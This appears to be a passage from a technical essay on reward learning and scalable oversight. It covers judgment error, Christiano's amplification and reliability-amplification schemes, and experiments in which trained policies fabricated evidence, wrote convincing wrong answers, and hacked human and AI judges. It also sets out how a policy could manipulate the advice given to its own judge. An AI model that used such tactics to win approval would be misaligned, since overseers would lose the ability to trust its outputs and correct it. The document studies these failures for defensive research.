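The policies in the original experiments were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems might do so, and that the curves from these experiments could then no longer hold. They advise caution about extrapolating from the curves.

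Gao and colleagues' set-up leaves out over-optimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which is its most important limitation. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labels were wrong, so even a reward model that matched them perfectly would have rewarded the trick. An experiment with a gold model can't detect this kind of error, because the gold model's scores count as correct by definition.

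## Is the error in the copy or in the judgment it copies?

A slow judge, unlike a gold model, can be wrong. When a policy's work gets worse while its reward rises, the developer needs to know whether the reward model is copying the judge inaccurately or the judge's own judgments are wrong, because a more accurate copy won't correct the judge's mistakes.

### Three quantities and two errors

Let r be the reward model's score for an output, s the slow score, and q the output's true quality on the same scale. The total error then splits into two parts:

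r − q = (r − s) + (s − q)

The copy error, r − s, is how far the reward model departs from the slow judge. The judgment error, s − q, is how far the slow judge departs from the truth.

Suppose a policy drafts contracts, which get marks out of 100. Before training, the average contract has a reward, a slow score and a true quality of 60. Training raises the average reward to 85, which is consistent with any of these outcomes:

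| What happened | Reward (r) | Slow score (s) | True quality (q) | Copy error | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad copy | 85 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| Bad judgment | 85 | 85 | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| Some of each | 85 | 70 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Real improvement | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |

True quality falls by 10 points in the first three rows. If the copy is bad, the reward model might overrate contracts that have all the usual headings, while the judge reads the clauses and marks them down. If the judgment is bad, the contracts might contain a loophole that the judge doesn't notice even after an hour.

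The developer can't observe q, but can check for a copying error by asking the slow judge to score a sample of the trained policy's contracts. If the copy is at fault, the slow scores average 50, which is 35 points below the reward model's average. If the judgment is at fault, they average 85, the same as if the policy had really improved, so rescoring can't distinguish those two cases.

A large copy error can be found with few slow judgments. If r − s varies from contract to contract with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over 25 contracts has a standard error of 3 points, so 25 hours of judging is more than enough to detect a 35-point gap. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 70 contracts.

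The sample has to come from the trained policy, and the judge has to follow the procedure that produced the training labels. If a stricter judge rescores the sample, the gap between its scores and the reward model's combines the copying error with the error in the original judgment. The two errors can also cancel. If the original judge overrates some outputs by 20 points and the reward model scores them 20 points lower than that judge would, they get the right reward by luck, and a more accurate copy would make that reward worse.

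Measuring the judgment error requires a source of truth outside the judging process, such as an answer key, a full set of software tests, or a deliberately planted flaw. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to train reasoning models with less human feedback, similarly says that evaluating a policy with the same family of judge that supplied its reward is circular. It suggests using a different judge, a sample of human ratings, or a task with checkable answers.

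The policy models that learned to invent usage policies belong in the bad-judgment row. They passed rescoring by the judge that their reward models had copied, and only people reading the outputs noticed the invention. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which they took to mean that the models had found an effective strategy. A sudden speed-up like this is a good reason to read some outputs, although a real improvement could look the same.

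### When the judge misreads the output

A judge can have the right values and still give the wrong score, because the score depends on what the judge believes the output contains. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, write this down for a judge who cares about certain features of an AI system's behaviour. For each feature ω, let λ(ω) be how strongly it is really present, ε(ω) how strongly the judge believes it is present, and R(ω) how much the judge values it. Then

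q = sum over ω of λ(ω) × R(ω)

s = sum over ω of ε(ω) × R(ω)

Subtracting one from the other gives the judgment error:

s − q = sum over ω of [ε(ω) − λ(ω)] × R(ω)

In the robot-hand example, the evaluators saw only a video, in which a hand in front of the ball seemed to be holding it. If a grasp is worth 10 points and the evaluators believe the hand grasped the ball (ε = 1) when it didn't (λ = 0), the judgment error is 10.

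Lang and Forré distinguish two reasons for such a mistaken belief. The judge may see only part of what happened, as with the video, or may see everything but be unable to work out whether a feature is present, as with the correctness of a long mathematical proof. Extra hours can help with the proof but not with the video, because rewatching it doesn't show what the camera didn't capture.

Lang and Forré propose modeling the judge's beliefs and using them to reinterpret the scores. If designers knew that the judge believed the ball was in the hand, they could credit the 10 points to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré prove that designers who know the belief model can recover the judge's values up to some ambiguity. The ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs across all her observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. If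 she believes the robot has grasped the ball exactly when she believes it has lifted it, designers can learn from her scores only what the two are worth together.

This is the only approach in this section that would correct a judgment error without finding a better judge. It is still theoretical, and designers would need to know a good deal about what judges believe. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large AI models could supply a good enough belief model, but this idea is preliminary and they did not test it.

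### Policies that convinced people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on judgment error, measured all three quantities. It trained policies on two tasks with known answers, using an automated stand-in for human approval, and then asked people to judge the results.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy, built on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one that imitated people who had judged such arguments without a time limit and one that learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

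The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The policy, built on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, received reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests of their own. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test the dataset had for that problem, 34 on average.

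Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but the evaluators approved their work more often and made more mistakes. The last column of the table covers questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
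| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The trained policies had learned to select or fabricate evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

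None of these evaluators supplied a reward during training, but the people apparently shared the weaknesses that the policies exploited in the automated rewards. Rescoring by those people would therefore have suggested that training had worked.

However, a judgment made in three to ten minutes is quick. The correct answers for QuALITY came from three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that slower judges would have caught many of these errors.

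Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later weakened the result considerably by finding bugs in the original code, including one that cut off the inputs (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). A policy given only part of the passage has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it may be able to increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. Switching to Llama 3.1 and making the set-up slightly more realistic removed the reward hacking, though the policy still learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the bugs, the result reversed, and training appeared to greatly improve the policy's true accuracy. They didn't rerun the other two settings, but they found that about 35% of the programming prompts had also lost part of their text.

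Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a policy an incentive to mislead people. The experiment is now best read as showing what happens when a policy can't learn the task but can learn to please its evaluators. This can also happen without a bug if the task is too hard for the policy.

### Policies that convinced AI judges

A more recent experiment produced the same pattern with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small Qwen3-4B model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct answers. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. The judge's verdict was itself the reward, so there was no copy error, and the whole gap between approval and accuracy was judgment error.

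After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers on new problems, up from 71.6%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge was already lenient before training, which accounts for about 51 points of the final 74-point gap between acceptance and accuracy. Training added the other 23. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's leniency hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

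The effect also appeared in judges that weren't used in training. Zhou showed the same answers to models from other families and to larger models from the same family. The last column of the table gives the percentage of correct answers each judge accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers it accepted. A perfect judge would score 100 points, and one that couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones would score 0.

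| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct minus wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31 → 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 21 → 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36 → 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 38 → 17 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31 → 9 points |

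Requiring judges from three model families to agree helped only a little, and using their agreement as the reward made things worse. The policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't one of them, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. A developer who rescores outputs with a different AI judge could therefore still miss most of a judgment error.

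Zhou's setup made this failure more likely, because it suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. When the policy could reason normally and got 84% of answers right, the gap after training was under 9 points. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs went wrong. Yang and colleagues cite Zhou's study as an example of a policy and an evaluator adapting to the same errors.

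Zhou found that Qwen3-4B, used as a judge, accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. The same model could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so under the first prompt it accepted errors it was able to catch.

The improvement occurs because a judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts is therefore at most its own error rate on those problems. When this method supplied the reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the deception, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

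The method needs a judge that can do the task, and a task where two answers either match or don't. On programming problems, writing a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Slow judges could similarly list what a sound contract should contain before reading the policy's draft. But no bound like Zhou's applies there, because two good contracts can differ.

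Judges also reject correct answers, and these mistakes can spread further. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from an AI judge when the model can either answer a factual question or say it doesn't know. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, although it got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the refusal. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem.

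Wrong answers that the judge rewarded had no such effect. The model memorised each one for its own question and didn't extend the error to others. This seems to conflict with Zhou, whose policy became more convincing on problems it had never seen. The tasks probably explain the difference. A false capital can earn reward on only one question, while clean-looking but flawed arithmetic can earn approval on any problem. If so, a slow judge's isolated mistakes do little harm, but a bias for or against a whole type of output does a lot.

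### The oversight lemma

Christiano's ALBA scheme is meant to avoid judgment error by keeping the judge more capable than the policy. Its induction argument needs the oversight lemma, which is roughly that a policy trained to earn high ratings from a benign, more capable judge will itself be benign. The reasoning is that the policy has no grounds to favor its own assessment of an action over the judge's, so if the judge rates the action highly, the judge is probably right and the policy can defer.

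Christiano called the policy's deference to the judge the weakest step in this argument. The policy may be right to defer on an action chosen at random, but training picks the action that the judge rates highest, which may have a flaw that only the policy has noticed.

Suppose the judge spots 95% of flaws in a plan and the policy spots 60%, independently of each other. The judge is the better guide to any single plan, but among 100 flawed plans, about three (100 × 0.60 × 0.05) have a flaw that the policy spots and the judge misses. If the flaw also makes a plan look cheaper or faster, the judge may rate those three above every sound plan. Selection then favours the judge's errors, just as it favours a reward model's errors.

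One of Christiano's replies is to make the judge much stronger than the policy. A judge that missed only one flaw in 1,000 would let through about one in every 1,700 flawed plans. That is a large improvement, but training produces many outputs. If 1% of a million outputs were flawed plans, about six would still get through, and training would make plans like them more common.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges of different strengths on school mathematics. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and gave an immediate yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer was correct. A policy with half a billion parameters was trained against those verdicts. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

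| Judge | Size relative to policy | Wrong answers accepted before training | After 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 times | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 times | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 times | 16% | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 times | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 times | 28% | 76% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges held up better, which supports Christiano's reply. But even the best judge in the table came to accept nearly half of the wrong answers, and judges of similar size from other families did much worse. One Qwen2.5-7B judge approved a solution that correctly set up the sum 5 + 8 + 28 but got 31 instead of 41.

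The policy's accuracy on new problems didn't rise noticeably with any of Wang's judges, and it fell with the weaker ones. Training this small policy on the correct answers for 150 steps didn't produce a detectable gain either. A policy three times its size gained about 5 points from the correct answers and nothing detectable from the judges.

Wang found that the judge's own accuracy was a better predictor of how badly it would fail than the gap in ability between judge and policy, which is the comparison the lemma makes. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, more accurate judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the ability gap was weaker and could have been due to chance. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations reliably. If the pattern holds, a judge that is much better than a weak policy still isn't safe unless it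 is also good at the task.

These judges had no time to work anything out, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a slow judge would do. It does suggest that with a stronger judge the problem settles at a lower level but doesn't go away. A stronger judge also costs more, so the reward model has fewer slow scores to learn from.

Christiano's other reply is to give the judge access to the policy's internal state. A judge who can see everything the policy has detected will no longer miss a flaw that the policy has detected. In practice, though, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and the judge needs some way to interpret it.

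Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for a pattern. It scored 99.3% (guessing scores 50%) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own policies.

The probe may have failed because the policy's internal state contained no sign that its answers were wrong, as might happen when a policy sees only part of the text. Access to the internal state helps only with flaws that the policy has detected, and a policy can learn to produce convincing errors without detecting them. Such errors fall outside the case Christiano was worried about, but they lower quality in the same way.

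### Arguments too long to check

The evidence that AI help makes judges more accurate is modest so far. Training models to debate raised judges' accuracy by about four percentage points. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training increased false approvals by 18 to 24 points, a much larger change, although the two studies used different judges and measured different things.

Debate has a theoretical limit, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, when an argument contains a false step that neither debater can locate. Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 1,000 steps that all look sound, and one of them is false. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the mistake. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

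A judge can't tell a flawed argument of 1,000 steps from a correct one when nobody can name a false step in either. Accepting such arguments means rewarding some false conclusions, but distrusting all of them means penalising true ones. Checking every step would show whether an argument is correct, but a single step may be as hard to check as the original question.

More time and debate can leave the judgment error in a slow score unchanged. Rescoring doesn't help either, because a second judge faces the same 1,000 steps.

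Prover–estimator debate, a protocol proposed in 2025, offers a partial answer. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. A theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, which removes the advantage of hiding a mistake.

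The guarantee depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the probability of the conclusion much. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be true isn't stable. If the steps are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is more stable, because no single piece decides the outcome. The protocol lets us trust slow scores on more questions, but it may still not cover a long proof or a contract in which every clause has to hold.

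## Do errors grow when the trained system helps to judge the next one?

In Christiano's cycle, each trained policy becomes the assistant that helps judge its successor. An error that one judge misses can therefore affect the scores in the next round. This can happen at many points, because a single slow judgment may involve thousands of calls to the assistant.

### From one failed call to a spoiled judgment

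Suppose an assistant fails on 0.01% of calls, independently, and a single failure is enough to spoil a judgment. If a judgment makes 1,000 calls, then

share of judgments spoiled = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the next policy inherits that rate and fails on 9.5% of calls as the assistant, almost every judgment in the following round contains a failure. Starting with a better assistant delays this but does not prevent it.

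| Assistant's failure rate at the start | Judgments spoiled, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 calls | 9.5% | nearly all | nearly all |
| 1 in 10 million calls | 0.01% | 9.5% | nearly all |
| 1 in 10 billion calls | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

A thousandfold improvement in the assistant allows only one extra round. Christiano recognised this problem in 2016, when he wrote that the probability of failure could quickly approach one even if it started out exponentially small.

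Error growth depends heavily on how many of the assistant's failures it takes to spoil a judgment. If it takes two, the first round spoils 0.47% of judgments instead of 9.5%, though the second still spoils about 95%. The failure rate would then shrink from round to round only if the first assistant failed less than about once in 500,000 calls. Christiano was thinking of an assistant that occasionally works against the judge, which could spoil a judgment in one call. An assistant that sometimes misreads a clause is less likely to decide the outcome.

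The share of judgments spoiled also depends on whether failures are independent. An assistant that fails on every call in one judgment out of 10,000, and never otherwise, has the same 0.01% failure rate but spoils only 0.01% of judgments. Clustered failures spoil fewer judgments than independent ones at the same rate, but they are much harder to remove.

The most doubtful assumption is that the next policy inherits the judge's failure rate. A policy that imitates the judge may well inherit it, but a policy trained on rewards responds to average scores. Suppose a sound contract should score 0.8 and a dangerous one 0.1, but a spoiled judgment gives the sound one 0 and the dangerous one 1. If 9.5% of judgments are spoiled, the averages are 0.72 and 0.19, so the policy still learns to write sound contracts. Christiano similarly argued that a judge that fails 1% of the time changes the reward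 by only 0.01. He thought the errors would need to be handled separately under imitation, and perhaps also under reinforcement learning if training was imprecise.

This protection works only if the spoiled judgments are scattered and don't consistently favour one kind of contract.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano's reply to compounding is reliability amplification, which means combining several runs of an assistant that usually works into one that fails less often. The simplest version asks three copies and takes the majority answer. If each fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability

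3ε² − 2ε³

At ε = 0.01%, that is about three in 100 million. A judgment with 1,000 such calls then fails 0.003% of the time, less than the initial 0.01% rate for a single call. If each call to the next policy fails at this lower rate, about 0.0003% of judgments fail in the round after that, so errors now shrink from round to round.

Voting on each call reduces errors more than voting on the whole judgment, because it stops an error before the rest of the judgment builds on it. Running the whole judgment three times and taking the majority verdict also triples the work, but it only cuts the failure rate from 9.5% to 2.5%. In Christiano's cost example, tripling the calls raises the overhead from 20% to 40%.

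With three copies and 1,000 calls, errors shrink only if the assistant starts out failing less than about once in 3,000 calls. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 calls spoils 0.3% of judgments in the first round, 2.7% in the second and nearly 90% in the third. Five copies would raise that threshold to about once in 100 calls.

Majority voting needs answers that either match or don't, but two good assessments of a contract may share little wording. Christiano therefore proposed that three copies discuss the question and each suggest an action. They then vote for every suggestion they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. It fails if two of the three copies are bad, but that is rare. More often only one is bad, which happens with probability of about 3ε if each copy has probability ε of being bad. If the good copies can't recognise each other's suggestions,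 the bad one wins a third of the time, so the failure rate is about ε, the same as for a single copy.

Suppose the good copies are fairly perceptive and a lone bad copy wins one time in ten. The failure rate per call falls to 0.3ε, but 1,000 calls still spoil about 3% of judgments. Christiano hoped to repeat the procedure by building groups of three from smaller groups of three. With these numbers, six levels would keep the rate from growing, but they would require 729 copies for each call and raise the overhead in his example from 20% to about 7,300%.

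Christiano expected something like this constant-factor reduction in most cases, and treated the much larger gain from majority voting as the best case. He also listed other limits:

- The copies need roughly equal abilities. One very capable bad copy could talk two weaker good ones into almost anything.
- A long task needs a shared plan. If the group adopts one copy's first step and only that copy knows what comes next, the others can't take over when it fails.
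- Time spent arguing is time not spent on the question, so the group may be less capable than a single copy working alone.

The last of these creates a trade-off. Suppose amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one step of reliability amplification costs Δ in capability and divides the failure rate by R. Undoing the damage takes log R′ / log R steps, so the scheme makes progress only if

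Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

With R′ = 1,000 and R = 3.3, as above, one round of amplification must gain more than is lost in nearly six steps of reliability amplification. Christiano thought this condition was plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". Nobody has measured these quantities for a real judge.

### Inputs on which every copy fails

Voting doesn't help with an input that defeats every copy. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that would persuade him to sabotage a group of his own copies. Ten copies who saw it would all try to sabotage the group. If 0.01% of inputs have this effect, the failure rate stays at 0.01% however many copies vote. Voting can also raise the failure rate on hard questions, because when three copies each fail 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

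This is a serious gap in a training loop, because rewarding a policy for persuading the judge in effect selects for arguments that work on every copy of the judge.

Christiano called the corresponding problem security amplification. The aim is to combine copies into a judge for which such inputs are harder to find than for any single copy. His main idea was to divide the input so that no copy sees the whole of a dangerous one. Suppose a copy fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could handle the structure of the sentence and others the separate words, each passing along only what its part means, so that no copy reads the whole phrase.

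To make this more precise, he imagined a careful person generating questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person produces question Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Questions that are rarer under this process are more complex. Suppose copies can split any question into pieces of complexity at most k₀, and the simplest attack on a single copy has complexity k_A. If k_A is greater than k₀, a question complex enough to contain an attack can be split into pieces that are each too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a single copy, and repeating the process should increase that complexity further.

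Christiano suggested testing the lower end by brute force. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and deliberate selection might find attacks ten to a thousand times faster than random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful judge, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Training a policy against the judge is a much more directed search than random sampling or deliberate selection, so finding no attacks among random questions would be only weak reassurance.

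Breaking everything into pieces also makes the system less capable. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and have to use a dictionary. Similarly, a loophole in a contract may exist only in how two distant clauses interact. Some bad arguments might also go undetected if each step looks sound by itself and the summary of the steps does too.

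Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that this way of dividing up the work clearly can't be enough on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Even a complete solution would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human judge, and a reward model trained on the secure judge's scores would still have weaknesses of its own.

### When the policy helps set its own reward

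Training a separate agent for every round is expensive and unlike ordinary practice, so Christiano also considered using a single agent that assists its own judge while being trained. He expected this to be more practical but warned that it has bad equilibria, in which the agent manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours manipulation.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest output earns 0.6. A manipulative one earns 0.2 from a judge with honest advice and 1.0 from a judge with manipulated advice. The same model writes the outputs and the advice. If a share m of the advice is manipulated, then

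average reward for manipulation = 0.2 × (1 − m) + 1.0 × m = 0.2 + 0.8m

When less than half of the advice is manipulated, honest advice gets a higher reward, so training removes the manipulation. Above half, training favors manipulated advice and spreads it until all the advice is manipulated. Nothing inside the loop then moves the model back toward honest advice, because an honest output would get a lower reward.

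One of Christiano's proposed safeguards is for the person to judge some outputs without the assistant. Write h for the reward an honest output earns, d for what a manipulative output earns from the unassisted person, and e for what it earns from a judge with manipulated advice. If the policy can't tell which outputs the person will judge alone, the bad equilibrium disappears once the share of unassisted judgments exceeds

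(e − h) / (e − d)

In the example, that is (1.0 − 0.6) / (1.0 − 0.2), or half of all judgments. If honest outputs already scored 0.99 and the unassisted person gave manipulative ones 0, 1% would be enough. The safeguard therefore requires the smallest share of judgments on tasks the policy already does well. It also needs a person who can recognise manipulation without help, which may not be possible on the tasks that called for an assistant.

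The other safeguard is to have an older version of the agent assist the judge. A new trick then earns no reward until the assistant has learned it too. This works if the older version dates from before the tipping point, but it can't repair a loop that has already passed that point. Updating the assistant less often is safer but gives the judge weaker help.

Christiano pointed out that both safeguards partly bring back the sequence of separate agents that this version was meant to avoid, though perhaps more efficiently. Using a single agent also makes it harder to ensure that capability rises gradually, which matters if the reward learning is reliable only for small increases in capability.

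### Yudkowsky's objections to the copying step

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of Christiano's approach, and Christiano answered it point by point. On amplification, Yudkowsky argued that a large group of well-meaning parts can carry out a computation that none of them understands, so their good intentions needn't carry over to the whole. His other main objections concern the copy.

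Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and would avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. He wanted to know how quickly this guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. A copy that behaved like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would probably be safe, but one that people simply couldn't tell apart from him might differ in any way they couldn't detect. Exact imitation would not solve the problem, because it would require a system more capable than the person it copied, and developers would already need to know how to make that system safe.

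Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't rely on it. The copies in his scheme could make many mistakes, as long as they didn't pursue goals of their own. He thought that a copy less capable than the original need not be dangerous, and that amplification should make up for the lost capability.

Yudkowsky also distinguished between training a system to do X and training it to do X and nothing else. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit radio signals. A reward based on the visible result encourages the program to solve the cube but doesn't discourage hidden side effects.

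Christiano answered that a more capable judge with access to the agent's reasoning should be able to spot the hidden behaviour, and that developers should search for situations in which the agent might act badly. He considered both tasks hard. He said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

They also disagreed about how many human judgments were needed. Yudkowsky understood one version of the scheme to train a million candidate imitators and use human samples to eliminate the unfaithful ones. He estimated that this could take around 14 million samples, each representing a day of human thought. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a constant number of samples for each bad imitator, and said he had since become pessimistic about using large collections of imitators. But he agreed that a millionfold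 slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the approach. By that standard, the overhead of about 5,000% calculated earlier from Ye and Benton's smallest trace copy is too high.

Yudkowsky's case against inexact imitation applies less directly to a reward model, because a reward model never offered the safety of exact imitation. His point about hidden behaviour still applies fully, though, and Christiano's answer to it again depends on judges being able to inspect the agent's internal workings.

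### Does "aligned" mean anything apart from capacity?

Christiano's scheme is supposed to make an aligned agent more capable while keeping it aligned. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, thought the scheme was good in practice but argued that one of its basic concepts, alignment, has no clear meaning apart from what an agent is able to do.

In his example, a reward matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. Each agent in the sequence agrees completely with the judge before it and passes the reward on unchanged. Eventually one agent becomes powerful enough to push the world into circumstances nobody considered, where maximising that reward is disastrous. The reward was wrong from the start, but the earlier agents were too weak for that to matter.

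This is a different kind of compounding from the arithmetic above, because no call ever fails.

Christiano replied that Armstrong's objection loses its force if "aligned" means that an agent is trying its best to do what people want. An agent would not be trying its best if it chose a goal for its successor that it could see would work against people. Armstrong answered that working out what people really want is the core of the problem. Christiano thought an agent could try to help without knowing that in advance, just as a person could sincerely try to help an alien with quite different values.

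Another participant pointed out that agents in the scheme maximise only their next reward, so their long-term planning comes from the judge. In unfamiliar situations, an agent should then do about as badly as its judge, instead of pursuing the old reward with great skill.

Christiano's definition does make the concept workable, at least informally, but it describes what an agent is trying to do, while a slow score measures what the agent did. Armstrong worried that an agent might generalise catastrophically in new situations. Christiano replied that this could happen even with a correct reward and was a separate problem in machine learning.

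### What the small experiments found

Christiano and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on the full cycle in 2018, using five algorithmic tasks. One task was to say where a given item ended up after the same shuffle of 64 items was applied many times. The expert split a question about 32 shuffles into two questions about 16, and so on, so errors could build up. If the agent got 1% of questions about two shuffles wrong, it would get about 15% of questions about 32 wrong, even if the later steps added no errors.

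The agent was always less accurate than the assisted expert it was copying, and the assisted expert was slightly less accurate on each level of question than the agent was on the level below. But errors didn't grow out of control. The agent learned the easier questions almost perfectly before it could handle the harder ones.

Several features of the design kept errors down. Answering a question took only three to ten calls, not a thousand. The simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, always received the correct answer from outside the agent. The expert returned a question mark when the answers contradicted each other. In the route-finding task, it compared two suggested next steps and kept the better one, a basic form of reliability amplification. The assistant's answers came from a running average of the agent's weights over about 1,000 training batches, a mild form of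 the older-version safeguard. Early tests suggested this made training more stable without slowing it much.

A judge of research plans or contracts has fewer of these advantages. The cycle also distilled answers by supervised learning, without a learned reward, so no policy was learning to produce outputs that a reward model overrated. The results show that repeated distillation of this kind can be stable when the decomposition is known and the facts at its lowest level are correct, but they don't show whether repeated reward learning is stable.

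Richard Möhn set out to study that case and find out whether the cycle needs explicit reliability amplification in practice. He planned to deliberately make the overseer in the 2018 code fail, measure how the failures spread, and then repeat the work with reinforcement learning. He left AI alignment research in 2020 before finishing the study.

His first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, covers only small supervised runs. In one encouraging result, the trained model became more reliable than the assisted overseer it learned from, perhaps because the overseer's failures were too irregular for the model to learn. This result contradicts the assumption that each policy inherits its judge's failure rate. Möhn warned that the experiments yielded few insights, and his mistakes made some of the other results useless.

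### Models trained on their own verdicts

In more recent experiments, a single model's own verdicts supply its reward. These experiments mostly use mathematics and other reasoning problems, where researchers can compare the reward with correct answers that the model never sees.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the same question. This can work at first, because a model's most common answer is often its best one. But in longer runs, accuracy on new problems collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as performance began to fall. The model had learned to be consistent whether or not it was right, which a model can do by answering "7" to every question.

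*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a model answer questions about its own solutions, such as whether they were correct. Accuracy rose strongly at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. The model had learned to write solutions that made it answer "Yes" even when they were wrong, and its reasoning became formulaic and unrelated to the problem. The collapse appeared only when the researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, so a shorter experiment would have missed it.

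The researchers prevented this by giving the evaluator the correct answer on a small share of prompts. Training stayed stable both in a run with answers on 10% of prompts and in one with answers on 1%. This resembles Christiano's suggestion of sometimes judging without the assistant, although an answer key is far more reliable than an unassisted person. If correct solutions were already earning nearly the full reward, the formula for unassisted judgments may explain why 1% was enough. When a model can't solve a problem, an honest attempt fails the check just as manipulation does, so checking gives the model less reason to avoid manipulation.

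Self-judging can also fail without a collapse, as in Zhou's experiment, where the model gained approval while its accuracy barely changed.

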